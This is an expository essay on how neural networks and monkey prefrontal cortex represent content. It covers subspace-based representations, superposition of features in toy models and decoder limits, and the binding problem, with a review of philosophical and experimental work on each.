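The rule has no exceptions because the two outcomes it allows are the only ones this network can produce. Probabilities would make the rule more informative, but the weights don't determine them. When the network represents "no dog", its chance of fleeing is the proportion of those cases in which the input is 01, and that proportion depends on the network's surroundings. Aizawa is right that each pattern has a definite outcome. But the patterns that realise A and B together may have no outcome in common, as with the fifth unit above, and that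 is enough to make a law about A and B soft.

The dispute then turned to what counts as a rule. Horgan and Tienson want rules to be tractable, roughly meaning that they are general enough to work as a program and don't simply list every input with its output. English alone has about 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words or fewer, and they think there are far more thoughts than sentences. They put the number of neurons in a brain at 10¹⁵, but the usual estimate is now nearer 10¹¹, which makes such a list look even less practical. Aizawa replies that a finite list is a valid program, and that these rules describe single steps in a network that already exists, so they need no more time or material than the network does. His reply shows that a list exists, but not that there is a shorter set of rules, which a psychologist looking for laws of thought would want.

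Horgan and Tienson have a better reply to the second premise. Even if the units follow simple rules, there may be no tractable way to work out which cognitive state a given point in state space realises. In that case, we could compute the network's path but not the sequence of thoughts it realises. Horgan and Tienson give no example of such a network, but the possibility blocks Aizawa's conclusion unless we have a usable rule for assigning contents to points.

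### From groups of units to subspaces

The first two units of the chimpanzee-and-onion network carry A, but another network could do the same job without giving A any units of its own. Build a second network whose units mix those of the first:

u₁ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₃
u₂ = 0.8a₂ − 0.6a₄
u₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₃
u₄ = 0.6a₂ + 0.8a₄

These equations rotate the state space, so they leave every distance and angle as it was. The two states from before become:

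| Contents | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and onions | (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8) | (0.54, −0.32, 0.78, 0.76) |
| Chimpanzees and bananas | (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.30, 0.10, 1.10, 0.20) |

In the first network, units 1 and 2 have the same values in both rows. In the second, every unit changes when bananas replace onions, so no group of units holds the chimpanzee pattern. The pattern is still there, though, because in both rows 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₃ equals 0.9 and 0.8u₂ + 0.6u₄ equals 0.2.

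These two weighted sums give the state's position in a plane that passes through the origin at an angle to the axes. The plane is a subspace, and the part of the state that lies in it is the state's projection onto it. The food pattern has its own plane at right angles to the first. If the angle were smaller, reading one pattern could pick up some of the other. A group of units is the special case in which the subspace lines up with the axes. The states that realise each representation still form a slab, but it is now tilted relative to the axes.

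If the second network's activations are a rotation of the first's, and the weights into the next layer are rotated to match, the two networks behave identically. An account that found a representation of chimpanzees in the first network but not in the second would have to explain why they differ in what they represent despite behaving identically. This is the main reason for defining representations over subspaces rather than subsets of units.

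The reason holds for a transformer's residual stream, whose axes have no special role. It is weaker inside an MLP, where rotating the activations before the sigmoid-like step would change the result.

### Sequences in the monkey brain

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which monkeys looked at a hexagon of six targets and saw three of them light up one after another. After a delay, the monkeys had to look at the same three in the same order. During the delay, the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, divided into three planes nearly at right angles to each other, one each for the first, second and third target. In each plane, the states for the six targets formed a hexagon, so one plane showed which target came first, regardless of which came second and third.

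Three planes with six positions each are enough to represent all 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences in which no target occurs twice. Each total state during the delay realises three representations at once. Many total states realise the representation "target 4 came first", one for each way to continue the sequence.

Xie and colleagues found that the neurons contributing to the different planes overlapped heavily, so a single neuron could help represent more than one rank. The monkeys' brains were therefore more like the rotated network than the original one. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which each neuron represents one location at one step and each step has its own population. Groups of neurons would be enough to separate the steps in that arrangement, but when the groups overlap, subspaces are needed to keep the ranks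 apart.

Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020) had earlier found a similar division between two kinds of information, reported in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a target and prepare a movement. The same population of neurons formed two subspaces, one carrying the memory and the other the preparation, with little dependence between them. Together, the two subspaces accounted for all the information about the target during the delays.

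Even when planes are nearly perpendicular, the brain may not process their contents separately. *A mechanistic theory of planning* cites later recordings in which the subspaces for different steps were not independent. Correlations between neurons reflected the structure of the task, even at rest. Perpendicular planes let a later stage read one item without interference from the others at that moment, but connections can still let the contents of one plane affect what appears in another.

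Perpendicular representations are not always learned. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (2023) trained artificial networks to hold two items in memory until a cue selected one of them. Before the cue, the networks represented the two items along perpendicular directions, as monkeys do. Untrained networks did too, because the two items reached them through separate, uncorrelated inputs. After a fully reliable cue, the trained networks rotated the selected item into a common subspace, so that later processing could read either item in the same way. This rotation also occurs in monkeys, and separate inputs alone don't explain it.

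A content may also change subspace while an animal holds it in mind. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2017) compared the neural patterns for eight remembered locations while the cue was on with the patterns about a second later. The code had changed, but the distances between the eight patterns were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91 between the earlier and later distances. The states that realise "the target was on the left" early in a trial may therefore differ from those that realise it later, and a single slab fixed for the whole trial would miss some of them.

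### What stops a state from representing everything?

If any group of units can carry a representation, one network state contains a great many candidate representations. Hinton and colleagues write that "any subset of the microfeatures" can define a type, where a microfeature is what a single unit stands for. An animal with 20 active microfeatures would then belong to 2²⁰ − 1 types at once, or about a million, and almost none of these would interest anyone or affect how the network behaves. Allowing representations to occupy subspaces makes the problem worse, because even a four-dimensional space contains infinitely many planes.

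It is also easy to find a reading that gives whatever answer we want. In the state (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8), 1.25a₄ gives 1 and 0.2a₁ − 0.9a₂ gives 0. If 1 means it is raining in Lisbon and 0 means it is dry, the same state represents both. Considering more states at once doesn't help much at first. If we assign any four numbers to four states of the network, and none of those states is a weighted sum of the others, some weighted sum of the units gives exactly those numbers. With 8,000 units, the same is true of up to 8,000 such states, so we could find a direction that matched 8,000 days of Lisbon weather in a network that had nothing to do with Lisbon.

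Requiring the reading to work for new states as well rules out the weather, but it still allows every property that really correlates with the network's activity. Baker and colleagues found correlation too weak a standard.

Requiring subspaces to be perpendicular does very little to help us choose which ones to look at. A four-dimensional space can be divided into two perpendicular planes in infinitely many ways, and untrained networks can have perpendicular codes too. Right angles do make it easier to keep two representations apart once we know what they are.

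A better restriction is Harding's second condition, that the network must use what the subspace carries. Some evidence from animals bears on this. Tang and colleagues found less information in both of their subspaces on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025), a shared subspace carried the animals' memory of a tone and, later, of a choice. In the medial prefrontal cortex, though not in the posterior parietal cortex, greater overlap between the two codes went with better performance. When the animals heard the tones passively, the decoder for the remembered choice could no longer identify the tone. These are correlations, and attention or effort might improve both the code and the performance. Showing that the animal uses the subspace would take an experiment that changes only the activity in it.

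The network must also use a representation across many states. Horgan and Tienson require the contents assigned to points in state space to fit how the network moves through that space, so that for a very large class of states, what the network does next is appropriate to what it represents. In the ape network, the pattern on units 1 to 3 meets this test because what the network learns about one ape carries over to the others through those units. The Lisbon reading fails because nothing the network does next would relate to rain.

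This restriction works only if the assignment isn't too flexible. If we could freely choose which points realise which contents, we could relabel the network's states at every step until its behaviour seemed appropriate to almost anything. Defenders of the account therefore need a fairly simple rule for reading contents, such as one fixed subspace, or a few subspaces with a rule for when each applies. But Horgan and Tienson's best answer to Aizawa was that there may be no tractable rule of this kind. If there is one, we can compute the network's path through state space and read off its representations at each point, which is much of what the Syntactic Argument requires. Horgan and Tienson could still argue that laws about the contents alone are soft, because two states with the same contents may lead to different results.

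## Several representations over the same units

In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the planes for the three targets shared many neurons but lay nearly at right angles, so a later stage could read one target with little disturbance from the others. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer of 100 units can represent at most 100 features in perpendicular directions. To represent more, the layer has to let some of their directions overlap. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers both use the term "superposition" for representations that share units, but they define it differently, and a network can meet one definition without meeting the other.

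### Shared resources

Van Gelder made superposition the defining property of distributed representation. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes a scheme in which a single point in the space of representations represents many contents at once. The contents share one set of units or weights, and no part of that set is reserved for any one of them.

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reviews the weaker definitions that van Gelder rejected. One requires only that a representation be extended, meaning that it uses many units for each item. In the chimpanzee-and-onion network, both patterns are extended because each covers two units, but they are not superposed because they share no units. Extended representations are also common outside connectionism. On some classical theories, a mental image occupies an area of the brain's surface, much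 as a photograph occupies an area of paper.

The network that linked two faces to two names shows full superposition in the weights. Each weight is the sum of two contributions, one for each pairing of a face with a name:

| Connection | From the first pairing | From the second pairing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to y₁ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x₂ to y₁ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ to y₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
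| x₂ to y₂ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

When the network receives the first face, (1, 1), the contributions from the first pairing produce (3, 1), the code for the correct name. Those from the second pairing cancel to (0, 0) because the two faces' input patterns are at right angles.

Van Gelder's definition covers both this memory and alternative patterns over one group of units, such as the patterns for different animals in Hinton and colleagues' agent module. No single activation vector carries two contents in either case. Van Gelder also describes a single point with many contents, which is the stronger claim and the one that matters here.

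Van Gelder also accepted that superposition comes in degrees. Two contents may share only some of their units, and how much they share depends on what we count as a resource.

The definition was meant to distinguish connectionist representations from classical ones, which consist of symbols. LibreTexts objects that classical representations are often superposed too. Many classical theories treat a concept as a set of features, and one feature can belong to several sets. For example, the feature "has wings" helps to represent canaries, bats and aeroplanes, so these representations share a resource.

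Andy Clark concedes much of this in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993). Classical programs can break concepts into small features, and some, such as ID3, which builds decision trees from examples, also learn from statistics. Clark argues that the difference lies in how a system stores what it learns, and is easiest to see during learning or when the system goes on to a new task. To learn a third face, for instance, the face network has to change weights that already store the other two, whereas a classical program can add a list of features for "penguin" without changing the list for "canary".

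The objection works against a definition that requires only that contents share a resource. It is much weaker against the stronger claim, because a list of a canary's features represents only a canary, not also a bat and an aeroplane. Van Gelder later accepted, in *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources at all. But whether one state can carry several representations doesn't depend on whether classical systems can do the same.

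### More features than dimensions

In machine learning, superposition usually means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Several earlier papers had speculated that this happens, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. Most later theory builds on their work. They treat an activation vector as a sum:

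h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here d is the number of features and m is the number of units. The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i at that moment, or 0 if the feature is absent, and wᵢ is its feature direction, a list of m numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features correspond to directions in this way.

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h and wᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists unit by unit and adding up the products. If every direction has length 1, the result is

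wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The sum is the interference. It is zero if the directions are at right angles, and otherwise it depends on which other features are active. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, their inner product is 0.5. When feature 2 is present at strength 1 and feature 1 is absent, feature 1 then reads 0.5 instead of 0.

Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in size, so one active feature barely affects the reading of another. If every overlap must stay below a small fixed limit, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer of 1,000 units can hold far more than 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions.

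Superposition requires features to be recoverable as well as overlapping. If a network gave ten features exactly the same direction, they would overlap completely and no decoder could tell them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a chosen error. The claim that a layer represents more features than dimensions then means that more than m features can be recovered.

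### Units that respond to several features

If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several features. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if the features it responds to are unrelated. They often find such units in language models, and superposition is a popular explanation, but not the only one.

Suppose a layer has two units and two features. We could give each feature its own unit, and then rotate the space by 45 degrees:

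u₁ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂
u₂ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both units now respond to both features. But the feature directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still at right angles, so 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ recovers f₁ without interference. These features are superposed on van Gelder's definition, since both use both units, but not on the modern definition, since their directions don't overlap and there are only as many features as dimensions.

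The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. If unit 1 carries f₁ − f₂ and unit 2 carries f₃ − f₄, four features share two dimensions, and a suitable decoder can recover all four as long as they are rarely active together. But features 1 and 3 have no units in common.

Units can also become polysemantic by accident. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features close to the same unit, and training kept them there even though other units were free. A list of what each unit responds to can't show superposition in the modern sense, because it gives neither the feature directions nor how well a decoder can recover the features.

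The same caution applies to brains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's sitcom co-star. This shows that the neuron took part in representing more than one person, but it doesn't show how many people its neighbours could represent between them.

### Five features in a plane

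The smallest interesting case has five features and two units. Place the five directions 72 degrees apart, so that they point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two corners apart have one of cos 144° = −0.81. Different combinations of features then give these readings:

| Active features | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
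|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 at strength 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If only feature 1 is active, its reading is the highest, but the readings for features 2 and 5 are too high. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. The function that sets negative numbers to zero is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and many networks use it where older ones used a sigmoid. The amount subtracted is called a negative bias. Longer feature directions can make up for the strength feature 1 loses.

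If features 1 and 3 are active together, the correction doesn't help. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at strength 0.62. Feature 2 gets the highest reading even though it is absent, and even a better decoder could not tell the two cases apart.

What the vector can represent depends on which strengths are possible. If features could only be fully on or fully off, feature 2 could not have a strength of 0.62, so the vector could only represent features 1 and 3. Only two of the 32 possible combinations, all five features on and all five off, would then produce the same vector, (0, 0).

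The five directions are spaced as evenly as possible in a plane, and they are the same in every row of the table. The readings are wrong when certain features are active together. Sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent, makes this rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only 2.3% of cases. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of cases, and the same pentagon is nearly useless. How accurately the contents of a state can be read therefore depends on which of them occur together as well as on the geometry.

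Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Suppose red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red made of one-third of full red, with no green or blue, then has the same vector as a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If mixtures can contain at most two of the three colours, every remaining colour has its own vector, but salmon and white are no longer possible. The triangle can represent any two features at once distinctly because no third direction lies between two of its directions, whereas the pentagon can't.

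### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coarse coding, in which units respond to large, overlapping zones. Its accuracy is proportional to n, the number of units. If the zones were small and didn't overlap, accuracy in a k-dimensional space would grow only with the kth root of n. A million such units covering a six-dimensional space would distinguish only ten values along each dimension.

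Five units with overlapping zones can distinguish seven positions in a row, as long as there is only one item. Unit A covers positions 1 to 3, B covers 2 to 4, C covers 3 to 5, D covers 4 to 6, and E covers 5 to 7. An item at position 1 switches on only A, one at position 2 switches on A and B, and one at position 3 switches on A, B and C. Each of the seven positions switches on a different combination of units.

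With two items this no longer works. Items at 2 and 5 switch on all five units, and so do items at 3 and 5, or at 3 and 6. If each unit could count the items in its zone, C would be at 2 for items at 3 and 5, which would distinguish that pair from the other two. But the other two pairs would still look the same, because both would put every unit at 1. Hinton and colleagues point out that, in general, counting allows a few nearby items but not many. Items far enough apart can still be told apart from other combinations. For example, items at 1 and 7 switch on only A and E, which no other combination does.

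They explain the gain by how much information each unit carries. A unit that is almost always off carries little, so when items are rare, enlarging the zones helps because each unit is on more often. If items are so common that even units with small zones would be on about half the time, the units already carry as much information as they can, and larger zones would reduce it.

Coarse coding also limits what later units can do with the information. Neighbouring items have similar patterns, so they tend to have similar effects. This is useful if the right response to an item is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, as it usually is for positions in space. It is a drawback when two neighbours need very different responses.

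### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models, argues that the old term "distributed representation" conflates two different strategies. He uses the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. Suppose a layer of on-off units has to represent four colours and four shapes, which combine to make 16 coloured shapes.

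A layer with one unit for each coloured shape needs 16 units. This local code is wasteful but flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. A later unit can also respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles, because each coloured shape has its own weight.

The layer needs only eight units if it has one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square switches on the units for "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition, because a few independent features combine to represent many things. What the network learns about green things can carry over to a green shape it was not trained on.

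Four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so they can represent up to 16 coloured shapes if each has its own arbitrary pattern. This is the most extreme form of superposition, in which the units can represent many unrelated items, but only one at a time. A weighted sum of the units generally can't separate the green shapes from the rest.

Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns. Features that can occur in any combination need a separate pattern for every combination, so d of them need 2^d patterns, and m units can hold at most m such features. If the features never occur together, the same units can hold about 2^m. Most real features fall somewhere in between. For 20 on-off units, which have 1,048,576 patterns, simple counting gives these limits:

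| Features that may be active at once | Largest possible number of features |
|---|---|
| Any number | 20 |
| Up to three | 184 |
| Up to two | 1,447 |
| One | 1,048,575 |

These are upper limits, and a code that reached them might be very hard to read. But they show why a layer can use both strategies if only a few features are active at a time. In one of Thorpe's codes, units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square. The colours share one group of units and the shapes share another, so each group is in superposition, but any colour can still be combined with any shape.

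Olah also points out a trap in the local code. A weighted sum can detect red there by adding up the units for all the red shapes, although no part of the layer represents red as such. By Harding's conditions, the sum would reveal a representation of red only if the network itself put those units to a common use. (Several coloured shapes at once raise the further question of which colour goes with which shape, and failures of this kind are known as the superposition catastrophe.)

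### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks overlap their features when they have to learn their own directions, which none of the above shows. Their networks had to compress a list of features into a smaller number of units and then reconstruct the list. The features were artificial, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to represent. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on more important features counted for more. To read the features back, the network took the inner product of the activation vector with each feature direction, added a bias and applied ReLU.

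In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features of different importance with two units. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it represented all five features, arranged in a pentagon.

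Without ReLU, the networks always kept the most important features, one for each unit, however sparse the features were. An extra feature would have added more error through interference than it removed. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because the function sets every negative value to zero. This is why the networks often put features in opposite pairs.

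With two features and one unit, the network could keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions. The best choice switched abruptly as the researchers varied sparsity and importance. With 400 equally important features and 30 units, many features ended up with the same few fractions of a dimension. A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension. One in a triangle has two-thirds, because three features share two dimensions, and one in a pentagon has two-fifths.

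Features that differed from the rest distorted these shapes. In a pentagon whose features were each active 5% of the time, making one feature more common pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

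Interference also made the networks more vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to their input, because an attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly altering many others whose directions overlap with its own. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition increased.

The experiments prove that training can produce superposition in networks whose features are known, but they don't show how common it is in large models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a product of their set-up, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a different measure of error, tends to mix many features in one large block, whereas the ReLU networks form small, separate shapes.

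In the model by Scherlis and colleagues, sharing a dimension can help only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average of the feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square, and it is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A feature that is 1 or −1 with a total probability of p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so in this model it should share a dimension only if it is active less than a third of the time and its importance is neither very high nor very low.

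### What different decoders can recover

Whether a feature counts as recoverable depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and a single unit carries h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with ReLU reads feature 1 from the positive part of h and feature 2 from the negative part. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel to 0 and it reports neither. This happens with probability p². The share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains is

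1 − p / (1 − p)

which is 89% if the features are active 10% of the time and 99% if they are active 1% of the time.

A linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Its best estimate of feature 1 is half of h plus a constant, so it gets feature 1 partly wrong whenever either feature is active. A nonlinear decoder can recover both features almost perfectly from the same unit, so a linear decoder's poor performance doesn't show that a feature is missing from the state.

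With d independent features of equal variance in m dimensions, even the best linear decoder leaves an average of at least 1 − m/d of the variance unexplained. This minimum is half for two features in one dimension and 60% for five features in a plane.

The limits are very different if the decoder only has to work when few features are active. Let d be the total number of features and k the largest number active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that a single linear decoder can read every combination of up to k features, to within a fixed error, if the number of units is proportional to k² log d. They also proved that no linear decoder can work with far fewer units, at least while k is small compared with d. The number of units required by this formula depends much more on k than on d, since doubling k quadruples it while squaring d only doubles it.

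Sparse optimisation needs fewer units than reading each feature separately. It searches for a combination of a few features that adds up to the activation vector. Results going back to Candès and colleagues (2006) show that a number of units proportional to k log(d/k) is enough if the feature directions are suitable, as random directions usually are. Doubling k then roughly doubles the number of units needed.

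In the triangle of colours, the search can recover a colour that a ReLU decoder misses. Full red mixed with green at strength 0.4 gives the vector (0.8, 0.35). Its inner product with the green direction is −0.1, so a ReLU decoder outputs zero for green. But the vector lies between the directions for red and green, so if we know that at most two colours are present, we can solve for the amounts and get exactly 1 for red and 0.4 for green.

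A researcher can run a search like this on a network's activations, and the sparse autoencoders now common in work on language models do something similar, but faster and more roughly. The network itself usually can't do such a search in one step, because its next layer takes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each. A layer's capacity as calculated from sparse optimisation may therefore be larger than the network can use.

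Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a decoder closer to what a layer can do, with inner products, a bias and ReLU. Each feature is either on or off, and the decoder only has to identify which are on. If each feature is on at random and the directions are well spread, the decoder almost always succeeds with up to about m / log d features active. If the directions are random and the decoder has to succeed for every possible combination of active features, the limit falls to about the square root of that number. With m = 10,000 units and d = 1,000,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, the two limits are about 700 and 27 active features.

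The gap arises because interference from different features can be positive or negative. In a typical combination of k active features, much of the interference cancels, so the total grows with √k. In the worst combination, all of it shifts a reading in the same direction, and the total grows with k. How many representations a layer can hold at once therefore depends partly on whether we need accurate readings for every combination or only for nearly all of them.

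All these limits concern storage, and computing with superposed features takes more dimensions than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of more features than the networks had hidden units, but Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that limits such computation for certain families of logical tasks. A layer can store the answers to d tasks in a number of dimensions proportional to log d, but a network of fixed depth needs a width of roughly √d or more to compute them. A vector may therefore hold more answers than a fixed-depth network of the same width could compute.

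### Features that occur together

Most of this theory assumes that features are independent, but in real data they rarely are. "December", for example, appears in the same text as "Christmas" more often than "wicket". Elhage and colleagues found that features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions in their networks if there was room, and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together often ended up opposite each other. The pentagon shows the benefit of this arrangement. When features 1 and 2 are active together, both can be read correctly apart from their strength, but the readout fails when 1 and 3 are active together.

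Prieto and colleagues went further and found that interference can help. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occurred together with the same strength, and both had the direction 0.71 in a space with one dimension. The reading for each would be

0.5 × December + 0.5 × Christmas

If both features are 1, both readings are 1. Half of each reading comes from the other feature, a contribution that the usual theory treats as an error. A linear decoder recovers both features perfectly, which it can't do for independent features in one dimension. The weights can also be smaller, since the two directions' squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2.

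The researchers tested this on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage and trained a network to compress the list into far fewer units and then reconstruct it. With 200 units, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 units, but they returned when the training penalised large weights, as it does for most language models. In a network with 1,000 units, the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Researchers had found similar clusters and circles in language models, and a theory in which networks always keep overlaps as small as possible doesn't explain them.

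In an experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations also ran in a circle, the arrangement of the features depended on the number of units. With fewer than six units, the network arranged the features in a circle and used their correlations. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and ReLU removed the interference. With twelve, the circle disappeared and each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

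Helpful interference causes errors when the usual pattern breaks. If "December" appears without "Christmas" in the one-dimensional example, the decoded value for both words is 0.5, and the vector is the same as if "Christmas" had appeared alone. The unit represents how much of the pair is present but not which word. A linear decoder can recover two features from one unit here only because they never vary separately, so the unit still carries just one independent quantity.

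## Keeping track of which property belongs to which thing

The binding problem is that a network can represent every feature in a scene correctly without representing which features belong together. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square beside a blue circle turns on all four units, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Because both scenes produce the same state, a decoder can detect all four properties but cannot determine which colour goes with which shape.

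Representing each property by a pattern over many units doesn't help if the network simply adds the patterns together:

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

The two sums are equal because they contain the same four vectors, and the order of addition makes no difference. This is true even if all four directions are at right angles and so don't interfere. No number of extra units would therefore separate the sums. This differs from the pentagon of features, where features 1 and 3 together looked like feature 2 because five directions had to fit in a plane, and three more units would have separated them.

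Hinton and colleagues illustrate the problem with dots on a plane. One group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position, with one unit for each interval. A dot at (2, 7) turns on unit 2 in the first group and unit 7 in the second. If there is also a dot at (5, 3), units 2 and 5 are on in the first group and units 3 and 7 in the second. Dots at (2, 3) and (5, 7) would produce the same state.

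This kind of code causes trouble even when only one item is present. Hinton and colleagues describe a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose each letter has its own unit, and a detector comes on whenever the weighted sum of the letter units exceeds a threshold. No set of weights can make the detector come on for the words only. All four strings end in g, so only the weights for the other letters can distinguish them. To accept both words, w + i and l + e must each exceed the threshold, so the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. But to reject the other two strings, w + e and l + i must each stay at or below the threshold, so the same four weights must add up to no more than twice the threshold.

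An ordinary computer avoids this problem by storing each dot as a separate record, with its two coordinates next to each other in memory. A list of activations has no records, so a network needs another way to mark which values go together.

### The superposition catastrophe

In 1961, Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks that could learn, described the difficulty of keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, gives Rosenblatt's example of a network with four units, one each for a triangle, a square, a shape in the upper half of the visual field and a shape in the lower half. The network can represent one shape and its location, but if all four units are on, the triangle could be above or below the square.

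Researchers now call this the superposition catastrophe, a term they trace to a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. The term is broader than "binding problem" because it applies whenever several patterns active at once form a blend that other patterns could also have produced. The pentagon is an example, although it involved no pairing.

Some psychologists think the brain avoids the superposition catastrophe by using local codes. In an example from a University of Bristol summary of the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's work, one unit responds only to the name Rachel, another only to Monica and a third only to Joey, so there is no ambiguity when all three are on. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested whether a network would develop such units by itself if it had to hold several words in memory at once.

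The researchers used a recurrent network with 200 hidden units, which received their own earlier activations as part of their input. The network saw a list of words one at a time, and after the last word it had to turn on the output units for every word in the list, in any order. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. Each network learned either 30 or 300 of these, in lists of a fixed length of one, three, five or seven words.

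The lists "ban, cop" and "can, bop" show why it is hard to keep track of which letter belongs to which word. Both lists have the same letters in the same positions within words, so a hidden layer that recorded only letters and their positions would represent both lists the same way.

Bowers and colleagues called a unit localist if its activation for one word differed from its activation for every other word by more than 0.5. A unit that reached 0.8 for one word and at most 0.25 for the rest would qualify. All the networks with 30 words learned the task perfectly. They had more localist units when the lists were longer and when the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit.

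When there were 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, no unit was selective for a single word, but some were selective for a single letter. Networks trained on one word at a time had no letter units, those trained on lists of three words had an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28.

Bowers and the other researchers concluded that networks learn selective units to overcome the catastrophe. The results for word units support this better than those for letter units. A unit for each letter can't separate "ban, cop" from "can, bop", just as Rosenblatt's units couldn't show where the triangle was. Selective units solve the binding problem only if they are selective for whole combinations, as the word units were. With 300 words and lists of seven words, accuracy was only about 20%, even though these networks had as many letter units as any of the other networks.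 Martin adds that the researchers recorded the units' responses only to single words, so a unit that seemed to stand for the letter n might have responded to something else later in a list.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, trained similar networks to recall lists of words in order. Networks trained on 30 words could recall lists of those words but almost never recalled new words made from the same letters. Networks trained on 300 words also did very well on new words, and they had developed letter units. Martin points out that the networks trained on 30 words had no localist units, so they must have kept familiar words apart in some other way. Removing one letter unit from a network trained on 300 words lowered accuracy on items containing that letter by an average of 25%, so the rest of the network must have carried much of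 the information about the letter.

Selective units can also appear when a network doesn't have to represent several things at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that learned to identify faces one at a time. Sixteen of its 500 hidden units each responded to only one person.

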